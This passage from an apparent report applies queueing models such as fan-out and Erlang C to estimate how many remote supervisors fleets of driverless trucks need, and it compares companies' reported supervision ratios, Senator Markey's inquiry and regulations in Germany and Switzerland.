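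Aurora could study fatigue without a simulator because it already tracks supervisors' performance and records their sessions. It could compare their response times and errors in the second and eleventh hours of a shift. Interiano's reply to Senator Markey included no such comparison.

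## Calculating how many trucks one supervisor can cover

A company can measure how often its trucks need help and how long each request takes to handle. Multiplying the two gives the total workload. Working out how many supervisors are needed is harder, because a truck may request help while its supervisor is busy with another.

### Fan-out

Researchers who studied people controlling several robots faced the same problem. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed a measure called fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can serve by going straight from one to the next:

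fan-out = (time a robot works alone + time the person spends on it) / time the person spends on it

Suppose a truck sends a request every two hours and each request takes three minutes. The truck drives alone for 117 minutes out of every 120, so fan-out is 120/3, or 40 trucks.

Nobody could work at that ratio for long. The supervisor would never have a free moment, and each truck would have to need help just as the previous request ended. In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied operators of unmanned aircraft, added waiting time to the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*:

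fan-out = time alone / (time the person spends + waiting time) + 1

If each truck also waits three minutes for an answer, fan-out falls to 117/6 + 1, or about 20 trucks. A truck may wait because the operator is busy with another truck or has not noticed that it needs help. Alerts should make the second kind of wait rare in an event-driven control room, although several participants in the Scania simulator study missed alarms.

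The revised formula takes the waiting time as an input, but the waiting time depends on how many trucks the supervisor has. Queueing theory provides a way to calculate the waiting time.

### The chance of waiting

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out in 1917 how often telephone callers would find every line busy. Call centers still use a version of his work, the Erlang C formula, to decide how many people to put on duty. It gives the chance that a request has to wait because every supervisor is busy.

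The formula uses the number of supervisors, m, and the load, a, which is the amount of work expressed as the number of people it would keep constantly busy. If 100 trucks each send 0.5 requests an hour and each request takes an average of three minutes to handle, they produce 50 requests and 150 minutes of work an hour, so the load is 2.5 people. These inputs are assumptions. When Senator Markey asked how often Aurora's trucks use remote assistance, Interiano answered only that the frequency varies.

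chance of waiting = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)! + X)

where X = (a^m / m!) × m / (m − a)

With five supervisors, X is 1.63 and the other terms add up to 10.86. The chance of waiting is therefore 1.63/12.49, or 13%. The average wait over all requests, including those that do not wait, is:

average wait = chance of waiting × handling time / (m − a)

| Supervisors on duty | Trucks per supervisor | Utilization | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
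|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 83% | 70% | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| 4 | 25 | 63% | 32% | 38 seconds |
| 5 | 20 | 50% | 13% | 9 seconds |
| 6 | 17 | 42% | 5% | 2 seconds |

A load of 2.5 requires at least three supervisors, but with only three, a truck waits longer on average than its request takes to handle. Adding a fourth removes most of that delay, while adding a sixth saves only seven seconds per request.

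With five supervisors, requests that have to wait do so for 72 seconds on average, and about one request an hour waits more than two minutes. While one of the five is at lunch, the row for four supervisors applies, and the average wait quadruples.

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most requests are short and a few are long. Handling times vary because some scenes are harder to understand than others, and a few very long cases lengthen waits disproportionately. Suppose that 19 out of 20 requests take two minutes and the twentieth, perhaps a crash with police at the scene, takes 22. The average handling time is still three minutes. For a supervisor working alone with 20 trucks, however, the average wait rises from the 3 minutes given by Erlang C to 4.7, because requests that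 arrive during the long case have to wait until it is finished.

### Shared trucks and fixed trucks

The figures for four and five supervisors apply to teams in which any supervisor can respond to any truck. If each supervisor has a fixed set of trucks, a truck may have to wait for its own supervisor while the other supervisors are idle.

| Arrangement for 100 trucks | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
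|---|---|---|---|
| Five supervisors share all trucks | 13% | 9 seconds | 0.2% |
| Five supervisors with 20 trucks each | 50% | 3 minutes | 22% |
| Four supervisors share all trucks | 32% | 38 seconds | 2.6% |
| Four supervisors with 25 trucks each | 63% | 5 minutes | 33% |

Four supervisors who share trucks answer much faster than five who don't. To cut the chance of waiting to 13% when each supervisor has a fixed set of trucks, each could cover only five, so the fleet would need 20 supervisors on duty.

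The table somewhat overstates the waits for fixed trucks. In Erlang's formula, requests keep arriving at the same rate however many trucks are already waiting, but a waiting truck does not send another request. When one supervisor has 20 trucks, a calculation that allows for this gives a 46% chance of waiting and an average wait of 2 minutes 20 seconds. The gap between the two arrangements is still large.

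Rudin and colleagues also conclude that fixed assignments need more staff, and that the number needed grows in proportion to the size of the fleet. They add that a shared queue provides less active oversight of each vehicle.

A supervisor who already knows a truck's trip may handle its request faster. When five supervisors share a queue, they get a truck moving again in an average of 3 minutes 9 seconds, including the wait. Supervisors with 20 fixed trucks each could match that only if they cut their handling time from 3 minutes to about 2 minutes 4 seconds. Familiarity might save that much on a complicated closure, but probably not on a simple confirmation. A company can get some of the benefits of both familiarity and a shared queue by sending each request first to the supervisor who knows the truck, then to anyone who is free if that supervisor is busy.

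### Busier trucks and larger fleets

The next table shows how many supervisors 100 trucks need if they share all requests and no more than 15% of requests may wait.

| Requests from each truck | 1 minute per request | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 10 hours | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| One every 2 hours | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| One every hour | 4 | 9 | 15 |

Doubling the handling time increases the number of supervisors needed by as much as doubling the request rate, since either one doubles the load. Engineers can therefore let each supervisor cover more trucks by making requests rarer or quicker to answer. However, if better software removes mainly the simple requests, the average handling time may rise.

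Daily averages are a poor basis for this calculation. If the 100 trucks send 75 requests in a busy hour instead of 50, the chance that a request has to wait for one of the five supervisors rises from 13% to 46%, and the average wait rises from 9 seconds to 67. A company should staff for its busy hours, or at least know how long its trucks wait during them.

The possible ratio also depends on the size of the fleet. With one three-minute request per truck every two hours, and the same 15% limit, the numbers are:

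| Trucks on the road | Load | Supervisors needed | Supervision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 people | 2 | 1:10 |
| 100 | 2.5 people | 5 | 1:20 |
| 1,000 | 25 people | 32 | 1:31 |

The trucks and supervisors perform equally well in all three fleets. Larger fleets have a higher ratio because random peaks and lulls in requests partly cancel out, so a smaller share of supervisors has to be idle at any moment. As the fleet grows, the ratio approaches the fan-out of 40 but cannot exceed it. A company that goes from 1:10 to 1:20 may therefore have improved its software or just bought more trucks.

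The calculations leave out periodic checks, which would take about 1.1 more people if each truck got a 20-second check every half hour. Supervisors can put off a check when a request arrives, so the checks delay requests less than the extra workload suggests.

### An estimate for every vehicle in the United States

Goodall's *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (2020) used Erlang C to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if all its vehicles drove themselves. He calculated from travel surveys that 25.3 million vehicles would be on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift.

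Goodall had no data on how often automated vehicles request help, so he used disengagements instead. A disengagement is when a test vehicle in California left automated mode because of a fault or because its driver needed to take over. Waymo's cars averaged 17,847 kilometers between disengagements in 2018, or one every 397 hours at 45 kilometers an hour, the average speed of US traffic.

He then set a limit on how often a vehicle could need help and find nobody free. This should happen no more often than a human driver becomes incapacitated, which he estimated from medical events among airline pilots at 2.32 times per 10 million hours. At one request per 397 hours, the limit allows about one request in 11,000 to wait.

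| Average time between requests | Operators at 1 minute each | At 5 minutes | At 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,445,392 | 7,193,604 | 14,371,422 |
| 10 hours | 146,812 | 724,424 | 1,444,296 |
| 397 hours | 4,074 | 19,072 | 37,538 |
| 1,000 hours | 1,710 | 7,772 | 15,184 |

These numbers include off-duty employees. Goodall added the day and night shifts, then doubled the sum because each person works four days and has four off. Of the 19,072 operators, about 5,600 would be on duty in the busiest hour, or one for every 4,500 vehicles.

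That ratio is no guide for trucks, because it depends almost entirely on the request rate, which Goodall estimated from disengagements for lack of better data. Test drivers started some of the disengagements, and the cars may have failed to notice other situations in which they needed help. Waymo's cars also drove mostly on slow streets, which distorts the conversion from kilometers to hours. If each vehicle sent a five-minute request every hour, the country would need 7.2 million operators, more than the 4.4 million people who then drove for a living. The table is most useful for showing how much the results depend on replacing disengagements with real data.

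In Goodall's very large pool, tightening the permitted failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion required only 6.3% more operators. In the busiest hour, 5,600 people are on duty, with enough work for about 5,300. Smaller pools need proportionally more spare staff. For Uber's worldwide driving in 2018, Goodall calculated that 208 employees would be needed at five minutes per request. About 52 of them would be on duty, with enough work for 29. Under the same limit of one wait in 11,000 requests, the example fleet of 100 trucks needs 11 supervisors to do the work of 2.5.

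Goodall's pool of operators is also idealized. Any operator can help any vehicle in the country, so every operator must know every manufacturer's software and every state's roads. A trucking company with its own control room would get only the benefits of pooling that its own size allows.

### When a request cannot wait

Erlang C suits a truck that can stop safely and wait for an answer. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) analyzes a more dangerous situation, in which an automated vehicle is about to merge onto a highway and might reach the merge point at the same time as another vehicle. A supervisor has to take control within seconds, and if nobody is free, the vehicle merges unsupervised.

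With k supervisors and a load of a, the share of vehicles that get no supervisor is:

share unsupervised = (a^k / k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^k/k!)

If requests from the 100 trucks were this urgent, 7% of them, or three or four an hour, would arrive when all five supervisors were busy. It would take nine supervisors to keep unanswered requests below one in 1,000, and 14 to keep them below one in a million. With 14, each supervisor would cover about seven trucks, compared with 20 when trucks can wait. Aurora's requirement that a truck stay safe when nobody answers therefore determines which formula applies and how many people the company has to employ.

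Hickert and colleagues also estimate that one person could supervise every merge for 18 highway vehicles. They assume a 15-mile highway trip at 50 miles an hour, which takes 18 minutes and includes one merge that occupies a supervisor for a minute. (For vehicles that also use other roads, the paper gives the upper figure as 52 in one place and 66 in another.)

The figure of 18 is the fan-out at 100% utilization, a theoretical bound that requires tasks to arrive "without gaps or delays". With merges at random times, a supervisor with 18 vehicles would often face two merges at once. The number also depends heavily on trip length. By the same arithmetic, if each truck merged once on the 15-hour run from Fort Worth to Phoenix, one supervisor could cover 900 trucks. The model also assumes that the supervisor drives the vehicle remotely, which Aurora's trucks do not permit.

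The paper's main finding, which is more useful for trucking, is that preventing requests to supervisors improved coverage more than any realistic increase in staff could have. Hickert and colleagues compared adding supervisors with having automated vehicles on the highway slow down to open a gap for the merging one. When 30% of vehicles were automated, the same team of supervisors covered just over 90% of risky merges without this cooperation and 99.9999% with it. These figures come from equations for idealized traffic on a ring road, so the size of the improvement on a real highway is unknown.

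### Thirty trucks at one closure

All of these formulas assume that the timing of one truck's request is unrelated to the timing of the next. This assumption is often false on a freight corridor, because many trucks drive the same road and run the same software.

Suppose a road closure stops 30 of the 100 trucks at once. If each request takes exactly three minutes, five supervisors need 18 minutes to clear all 30. The first five trucks get an immediate answer and the last five wait 15 minutes. The average wait is 7.5 minutes, nearly 50 times the 9 seconds that Erlang C predicts for an ordinary hour.

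Meanwhile, the other 70 trucks keep sending about 35 requests an hour. If the supervisors handle these as well, the backlog lasts about 28 minutes.

Averages hide this risk, as they do with alarm floods in industrial plants. The fleet sends about 8,400 requests in a week of continuous operation, so 30 more increase the total by less than half a percent.

Goodall's two papers show how much simultaneous requests matter. In 2020 he tested his national staffing plan by adding a million vehicles in the busiest hour, as if people were fleeing a terrorist attack. Each vehicle still requested help at the usual rate. On the night shift, 57% of requests had to wait, but the average wait was only 8 seconds. (Goodall describes this as the wait for vehicles in the queue. His formula averages over all requests, so those that queued waited about 14 seconds.)

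*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) describes a scenario in which every vehicle on the road in Boston needs a remote driver at the same moment. There would be 147,000 vehicles and only 19,072 operators in the whole country, most of them off duty. If the 5,600 operators on the busiest shift did nothing else and spent five minutes on each vehicle, they would need more than two hours to handle them all.

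### The San Francisco power failure

The backlog of requests from Waymo's robotaxis on December 20, 2025, when traffic signals failed across San Francisco, is the best-documented real case.

The total work was probably manageable. Waymo's cars crossed dark signals more than 7,000 times, but the company did not say how many of those crossings involved a request. If every crossing had required 30 seconds of an agent's time, the work would have taken about 58 hours. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, according to its reply to Senator Markey. Together, they could do that much work in about 50 minutes.

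So the timing of the requests was probably a bigger problem than their number. The control room would have appeared to have plenty of capacity if the requests had been averaged over the day. The calculation leaves out cars that froze and never crossed, and it counts all 70 agents, though some may not have been certified to handle this kind of request.

A highway closure is in one way easier to handle than a citywide traffic signal outage, because trucks usually face the same obstacle in the same place.

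### Storms on one corridor

A storm lasts longer than a closure and can raise both the number of requests and the time each one takes. Suppose 40 of the 100 trucks are in heavy rain, and each sends two requests an hour that take five minutes apiece. If the other 60 need their usual amount of help, the load rises from 2.5 people to 8.2.

Five supervisors cannot keep up with the requests. If trucks stop while they wait, the queue eventually levels off, but only because stopped trucks send no new requests. By then, a request waits about 19 minutes, and 18 of the 40 trucks in the storm are stopped at any moment. Meeting the 15% limit on waiting again would take 13 supervisors.

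Goodall points out that hurricanes and snowstorms come with some warning, so a company can schedule more operators. This works well when forecasters see a storm a day ahead, but thunderstorms in Texas often form within hours, and forecasters may know only that they are likely somewhere along a corridor.

### Shared software and map faults

If a new software release misreads a common road marking, every truck running it may send a request when it reaches such a marking. If all 100 trucks stopped at once, five supervisors would need an hour to answer them at three minutes each. The trucks might then stop again at the next marking, because the answers would not fix the software.

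A shared map can do the same. Goodall (2024) describes how a government could keep automated vehicles off the road during an emergency by entering closures or imaginary barriers into their digital maps. He discusses deliberate restrictions, but a mistaken map update could stop trucks in the same way. Mapping services already receive road closures automatically from transportation agencies, so the mistake could come from outside the trucking company.

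Adding supervisors is a poor way to handle such faults. Installing a new release or map on ten trucks first would limit the first wave to ten requests, which five supervisors could answer in six minutes. The company could then restore the old version on those ten trucks before the other 90 had the problem.

### Losing a control room

When a control room loses power or has to be evacuated, requests keep arriving but no one can answer them. If all five supervisors are away for 30 minutes, 25 requests build up. After they return, new requests take half their time, so they need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog. Four supervisors would need 50 minutes, so spare capacity that seems unnecessary on an ordinary day shortens the recovery.

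Rudin and colleagues advise companies to prepare an alternate site and decide in advance how quickly it must reach full capability. They note that staff who know one area or set of tools may struggle when they move to another, so local staff should brief the newcomers.

Aurora has supervisors in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh, while Motional's agents all work in Las Vegas. Waymo has four sites, and its system automatically reassigns work when one fails. If a company with two sites put three of its five supervisors at one and two at the other, losing the larger site would leave two people to do the work of 2.5, and the queue would grow until the site reopened. To keep four supervisors after losing either site, the company would need eight on duty. With four sites, six would be enough, although nobody would cover the lunch break at a site with one supervisor.

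A communications failure can cause a surge in supervisors' work if vehicles are programmed to stop when they lose their connection. Nuro, which develops automated driving software, told Senator Markey that its vehicles automatically come to a safe state if they lose all connectivity. A trucking company with that rule could have 100 trucks on the shoulder after a network failure of a few minutes. If each truck then needed a three-minute approval to restart, five supervisors would take an hour to get them all moving. Trucks that keep driving through a gap in coverage avoid this backlog.

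### What helps in a surge

When many trucks stop for the same reason, the most effective remedy is to give them all the same answer. In the closure with 30 trucks, one supervisor might need five minutes to study the detour and three to watch the first truck complete it. That is about eight minutes of work instead of 90, and it leaves four supervisors free for other trucks. A shared answer helps much less in a storm, where each truck may have stopped for a different reason.

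Reserve staff help with long surges. Rudin and colleagues suggest floating staff, an idea from hospitals, where a team of nurses trained in several departments moves to whichever is short-staffed. For the closure, how soon the reserves start matters as much as how many there are. Ignoring the other trucks' requests, five extra supervisors who start after ten minutes cut the time to clear 30 requests from 18 minutes to 14. If they start within one minute, it falls to 9.5. People at home or in another building are therefore useful in a storm but almost useless for a sudden closure. Reserves who can start at once have to be in the control room already, doing work they can drop, such as trend reviews.

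Reserves also need practice. Rudin and colleagues recommend training staff to handle several incidents at once, because the combination may call for different decisions than each incident would alone.

Releasing fewer trucks reduces supervisors' workload only gradually. If 100 trucks are spread evenly along a 15-hour route and the company stops all departures, 93 are still on the road after an hour and 80 after three. This helps if it begins before a storm arrives. To reduce the workload faster, a company would have to send trucks already on the road to terminals or truck stops, which adds some work for supervisors.

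Zoox can reduce its supervision load faster than a long-haul trucking fleet can, by making fewer robotaxis available. An average vehicle trip in the United States lasts about 20 minutes, according to Goodall, so a robotaxi fleet that stops accepting passengers can empty most of its cars within half an hour.

In its reply to Senator Markey, Zoox said that it monitors the utilization of its remote staff in real time, but it did not say what level triggers a reduction. Utilization is a sensible warning of a gradual rise in work, because waits grow steeply as it approaches 100%, but it gives little warning of a closure. In the 100-truck example, utilization is about 50% until the 30 trucks stop, then 100% for nearly half an hour. The number of trucks waiting and the age of the oldest request would show the surge within a minute.

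## Supervision ratios that operators report

Truck operators do not publish how often their trucks request help or how long each request takes to handle. A few have announced a target supervision ratio, and Waymo has disclosed enough data for outsiders to calculate the ratio for its robotaxis.

| Operator and date | Vehicles and setting | Supervisor's task | Ratio | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
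| Einride, 2019 | Electric trucks between warehouses in Sweden | Remote driving when a truck needs it | 1:10 | Goal |
| Aurora, February 2025 | Highway trucks between Dallas and Houston | Advice on request | 1:10 | Initial goal |
| Kodiak, 2026 | Trucks on private roads; highway trucks with an observer | Command center work; remote driving at low speed | Not given | – |
| Bot Auto, August 2026 | Highway trucks in Texas | Contact with first responders; limited vehicle functions | Not given | – |
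| Waymo, February 2026 | Robotaxis in six US cities | Advice on request, from a shared pool | About 1:43 | Fleet average, calculated from vehicles owned |

None of these figures is a measured limit, which would be the number of vehicles beyond which tests showed supervisors starting to fail.

### Two goals of one to ten

IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Trucks Will Always Need People* reported in March 2019 that Einride's chief executive, Robert Falck, wanted one person for every ten trucks. In the company's trials between two warehouses in Sweden, a person had to take over by remote control in roughly 10% of tests. If each takeover had lasted the whole trip, ten trucks would have kept one remote driver busy all the time. Shorter takeovers would have left the driver some free time, but the article does not give their length.

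Aurora announced the same number for a different job, answering requests from trucks. Transport Topics' *Aurora's Driverless Trucks Prep for April Milestone* (2025) described an initial goal of "one human monitoring 10 trucks", though "monitoring" suggests continuous watching. In one example from that month, a truck in Houston slowed down and asked for input when it came upon a funeral procession with a police motorcycle directing traffic. A specialist looked at the scene and advised the truck to proceed. The specialist responded within seconds, according to AllMind's *AUR Q4 2024 Earnings Call*.

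Aurora had too few trucks at first to reach its goal of 1:10. It was running two a day when it reported its results for the first quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), so even with only one specialist on duty, the ratio was no higher than 1:2. ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* (2026) reported that the fleet had grown to 30 trucks by February 2026. If all 30 were on the road, Aurora would need three specialists on duty to meet the goal, and a fleet of 200 would need 20. Aurora has not said how many specialists it has.

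### Kodiak and Bot Auto

Kodiak AI's remote staff do more than one kind of work. The company lists managers, leads, operations specialists and fleet specialists in its command center. It also uses technology from Vay, a remote-driving company, so people can drive trucks remotely into and out of customers' sites and in other low-speed situations, such as when a police officer is giving hand signals. Fleet Maintenance reported in *Kodiak, Vay partner on Assisted Autonomy operations* that these drivers hold commercial licenses and sit at stations with a steering wheel and pedals.

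A remote driver can handle only one truck at a time, so the ratio depends on how much of each trip needs remote driving. Suppose a truck needs ten minutes of it at each end of a four-hour trip. One driver could then serve at most 12 trucks, and only if no two needed remote driving at the same time. If two trucks reached their destinations together, one would have to wait at the gate. A single ratio for Kodiak would therefore not show the separate limits for answering alerts and for remote driving.

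Any supervision ratio for Kodiak's highway trucks would still be a planned figure. In September 2026 the company said it had completed 93% of its safety case for driverless long-haul trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

CCJ's *No driver, no remote pilot, no problem* reported that Bot Auto has a fleet of 12 trucks, so its ratio cannot exceed 1:12. Bart Teeter, the company's director of fleet and operational safety, said in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* that first responders who need an assistant should face no delay. A lone assistant on the phone with one officer could not answer a second officer right away. If Bot Auto keeps two assistants on duty to prevent this, its ratio is at most 1:6.

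Small fleets have low ratios for this reason, and a low ratio does not mean that the trucks need much help. At a company with 12 trucks and two assistants, both assistants may be idle for most of the night.

### Waymo's 70 agents

In its reply to Senator Markey, Waymo said that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles. Dividing one by the other gives 43 vehicles per agent. (Futurism put it at "41 or so".)

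The agents work as a pool and each helps one car at a time, so no agent watches 43 cars. The figure of 43 is the number of cars in the company's fleet per agent, and it doesn't measure how many cars a person can follow.

Vehicles on the road are a better denominator than vehicles owned, because parked cars raise the ratio but rarely need advice about driving. Waymo did not say how many of its cars are on the road at once, but its mileage allows an estimate. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, including stops, about 1,590 are driving at any moment, or 23 per agent. At 20 miles an hour, the ratio would be 17 per agent. These are weekly averages, and the ratio on a Saturday evening is probably higher.

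The ratio depends just as much on which people are counted. Keeping 70 posts filled day and night takes about 294 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness.

| What is counted | Waymo's ratio |
|---|---|
| Vehicles owned per agent on duty | 1:43 |
| Vehicles driving per agent on duty, at an average of 15 miles an hour | 1:23 |
| Vehicles owned per agent employed | 1:10 |

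A company that wanted to look efficient could quote the first row, and a critic could quote the last.

Breaks also increase the number of trucks each working supervisor covers. May Mobility gives its agents ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch. In a day of eight and a quarter hours, they work for six hours and 55 minutes, or 84% of the time. If a company with that schedule had one person on shift for every ten trucks, each person at a desk would cover about 12.

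Waymo's figures also put an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the cars make more than 400,000 paid trips in that time. That leaves at most about 106 seconds of agent time per trip, including time spent idle, checking whether a car is clean or dealing with a collision. The average driving request must therefore be short, or most trips must need no answer from a human.

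The 1:43 ratio should not be applied directly to trucks. Waymo's cars drive about 340 miles for each hour an agent is on duty, which by mileage is equivalent to one supervisor for about five highway trucks traveling at 65 miles an hour. Aurora's goal of ten trucks per supervisor would mean 650 miles per supervisor-hour at the same speed. However, neither vehicle counts nor mileage directly measures a supervisor's work. City miles contain far more intersections, pedestrians and double-parked vans than highway miles do, so Aurora's goal may well be easier to meet than Waymo's ratio.

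### Mining trucks

Mines have used driverless trucks for much longer than freight companies. Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, put its system into commercial service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, and large iron ore mines in Western Australia followed. The mining company Rio Tinto oversees trucks there from a control center in Perth, roughly 1,500 kilometers away. The mines' experience appears to be the best available evidence that a few people can supervise many heavy trucks.

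The setting makes supervision much easier, however. The trucks carry rock between a digger and a crusher or dump, on roads that the company built and the public cannot enter. They rarely exceed 40 miles an hour. Vehicles with drivers carry equipment that reports their position to the control system, and people need permission to enter the area where the trucks run. If a truck loses contact with the system, it stops. Stopping is reasonable on a closed road, where another vehicle is unlikely to hit the truck from behind at highway speed.

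If rock falls onto a haul road, a mine controller can also close that section to every truck and send someone to clear it. A highway supervisor can reroute trucks around an obstacle but cannot close the interstate to other traffic.

Field staff are also close by, so when a truck stops for an object it cannot identify, a worker can drive over and look, often within minutes. Suppose a mine has 40 trucks, with one controller and seven field workers on each shift. Its ratio is 1:40 if only the controller counts and 1:5 if everybody does. A trucking company that copied the 1:40 ratio would need a substitute for the seven field workers, because on a 1,000-mile route such workers would spend most of their time traveling.

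Crashes can happen even on closed roads. In 2014, a driverless haul truck collided with a manned water truck at an intersection in a Western Australian mine, although both vehicles belonged to the site and followed its rules. On a highway, the company has not trained nearly all of the drivers around its truck, and no control system reports their positions. Mining's safety record is therefore good evidence about driverless trucks under strict site rules, but weak evidence about how many trucks a supervisor can cover without those rules.

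### Help at the roadside

Before its launch, Aurora worried more about sending people to trucks than about the cost of remote advice. Transport Topics reported that about one trip in five needed help on site in February 2025, and that the company hoped to reduce this to one in ten by April. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said some problems, such as a flat tire, will always need a person on site.

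A load that scored 100% on Aurora's Autonomy Performance Indicator (API) needed no on-site support.

| Period | Loads without on-site support |
|---|---|
| Late October 2024, Dallas–Houston | Over 80% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 79% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024, without its first two weeks | 88% |
| Release software, reported with first-quarter results in 2025 | 95% |

The October figure comes from Aurora's *Preparing for Driverless Operations*. The quarterly average was low because of a software problem in the first two weeks, which the company then fixed, according to *Aurora gets closer to fully driverless freight deliveries*. If Aurora hauled about the same number of loads every week, only about 29% of loads in those two weeks can have gone without on-site support, and the other seven in ten needed somebody to go to the truck. Roadside crews sized for the quarterly average would have had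 about a third of the people needed during those weeks.

The newest figure, 95%, comes from MarketBeat's automatically generated summary of the earnings call. It means that one load in 20 needed help on site. The figure covers loads like those Aurora planned to carry at launch, so it may not hold for today's longer routes and wetter weather. Trips with an observer in the cab are hard to compare because the observer could help the truck get going again.

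Sending a crew to even one load in 20 requires a lot of people. The next table is for a hypothetical company with 200 trucks on the road around the clock. Each trip takes four hours, which makes 1,200 trips a day, and each visit occupies a two-person crew for three hours, including travel. The company also has 20 supervisors on duty and enough inspectors to examine every truck once a day, which keeps about five people busy.

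| Trips that need on-site help | Visits a day | Crew members at work at any moment | Trucks per person, counting crews, supervisors and inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 240 | 60 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 120 | 30 | 3.6 |
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 15 | 5.0 |

The supervision ratio is 1:10 in every row. Urmson's priorities made sense, because reducing visits from one trip in five to one in 20 frees 45 people, more than twice as many as the company would free by dismissing all its supervisors.

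### Who else is missing from the ratio

Conventional trucking companies also need some of this labor, since they employ dispatchers and mechanics and call repair firms when a truck breaks down. A fair comparison would count only the work that removing the driver adds. FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions*, a commentary from May 2026, describes a driver who notices a fault early, picks a safe place to stop and then manages the scene. Without a driver, the company has to divide these tasks between software, supervisors and crews. A driver can check a loose strap in five minutes at a truck stop, whereas a crew might spend two hours getting there.

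Observers have the largest effect on the number of employees per truck. Ten trucks with one supervisor have a ratio of 1:10, but if each truck also carries an observer, the company employs 11 people to run ten trucks. Aurora's second-generation trucks run without an observer, but Volvo and Paccar had not fully approved operation without one, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. The roadside assistance employees who ride in the back on some trips also belong in the count, because they help with breakdowns, as Lockridge reported.

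The reported ratio also depends on which jobs a company counts as supervisors. A company with a command center like Kodiak's could count only the specialists who respond to trucks and leave out the managers and leads who take over difficult cases. This would make the number of trucks per supervisor look higher on an ordinary day, although in a storm the managers may be responding to trucks too.

A change in who owns the trucks could reduce the number of staff a company reports, even if the same work is still being done. Charger Logistics, a carrier, has agreed to own and operate 500 trucks with Aurora's automated driving system, with deliveries expected in 2027 and 2028, according to Land Line. If Charger employs the inspectors and roadside crews while Aurora supplies the supervisors, neither company's staff count will include everyone needed to run the trucks.

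### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026. He asked how often their vehicles use remote assistance, how many people provide it and what internal policies govern it, including the ratio of operators to vehicles. His office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles, and none of the published replies includes a ratio.

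| Company | Frequency of remote assistance | Number of remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | "Varies" | Two sites, no number |
| May Mobility | Confidential | "Relatively small", at one site |
| Motional | Not given | One site, no number |
| Nuro | Not given | No number |
| Tesla | Not given | Two sites, no number |
| Waymo | Confidential | About 70 on duty, at four sites |
| Zoox | Not given | Several sites, no number |

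Markey asked the companies about their ratios and, in the same question, about their policies on escalation and lost connections. Aurora listed the subjects its policies cover, including training, escalation and network failures, but the list did not include ratios. Aurora and Tesla also declined to give a figure for the delay between their vehicles and remote staff.

The companies gave several reasons for withholding figures. Waymo said that competitors could use request rates and ratios to track its engineering progress, and that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. Nuro said that details could create security vulnerabilities. May Mobility argued that the numbers could be misleading because companies define their measures differently.

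The argument about definitions is the most persuasive, but it is a better reason for adopting a common definition than for withholding the figures. Companies could report how many requests a person answered per 1,000 miles and the average time spent on each, which would exclude requests that vehicles resolved alone. The competitive argument is weaker against disclosure to a regulator than against disclosure to the public, because a regulator can keep figures confidential. Waymo and Aurora both offered to discuss their operations with Markey's office, and Aurora had already briefed his staff in October 2025.

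Markey's office treats frequent help as a sign that the vehicles are less autonomous than companies claim. That is true if the vehicle could not have continued without the help. But a truck that requests confirmation of something it has already determined would increase the number of requests without depending on the answer. The frequency of requests still matters for judging a supervision ratio.

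PlusAI (2025), a truck developer outside Markey's inquiry, reported that 76% of its trips in the first half of 2025 needed no remote assistance, up from 69% in the previous half-year. The company plans a commercial launch in Texas in 2027 and aims for more than 90% at launch.

These percentages imply a rough request rate. If requests arrive at random, averaging r per trip, the share of trips with no request is e^(−r). A share of 76% then gives r = −ln(0.76), or 0.27 requests per trip, and 90% gives 0.11. On four-hour trips, that would be one request every 15 hours now and one every 38 hours at launch.

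The true rate is probably higher, because requests tend to cluster. A trip through a confusing work zone might produce five requests, but PlusAI's measure would count it the same as a trip with one. People also drove about 2% of the miles, and they may have handled situations in which a driverless truck would have sent a request. PlusAI does not say how long each request took. Its figure can still be tracked from one half-year to the next, whereas Aurora, Kodiak and Bot Auto offer no such figure for their supervisors' work.

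## What laws require of remote supervisors

Companies can decline to tell a senator how many trucks each supervisor oversees, but many need a regulator's permission before running trucks without a driver. Five questions are useful for comparing the rules: whether someone must be available to help the truck, whether that person must watch it continuously, what they must be able to do, what qualifications they need, and whether the law fixes a ratio of trucks to supervisors.

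All the rules below require somebody to be available. They differ on the other four questions:

| Place and status in December 2026 | Continuous watching by a person? | What the person must be able to do | Qualifications | Fixed ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: in force, covers heavy trucks | No | Approve maneuvers; switch off the ADS | Engineering or technician's qualification | No |
| Switzerland: in force, tested only at low speed | Real-time monitoring, possibly of several vehicles | Assist a vehicle or briefly drive it | No standard training yet | No |
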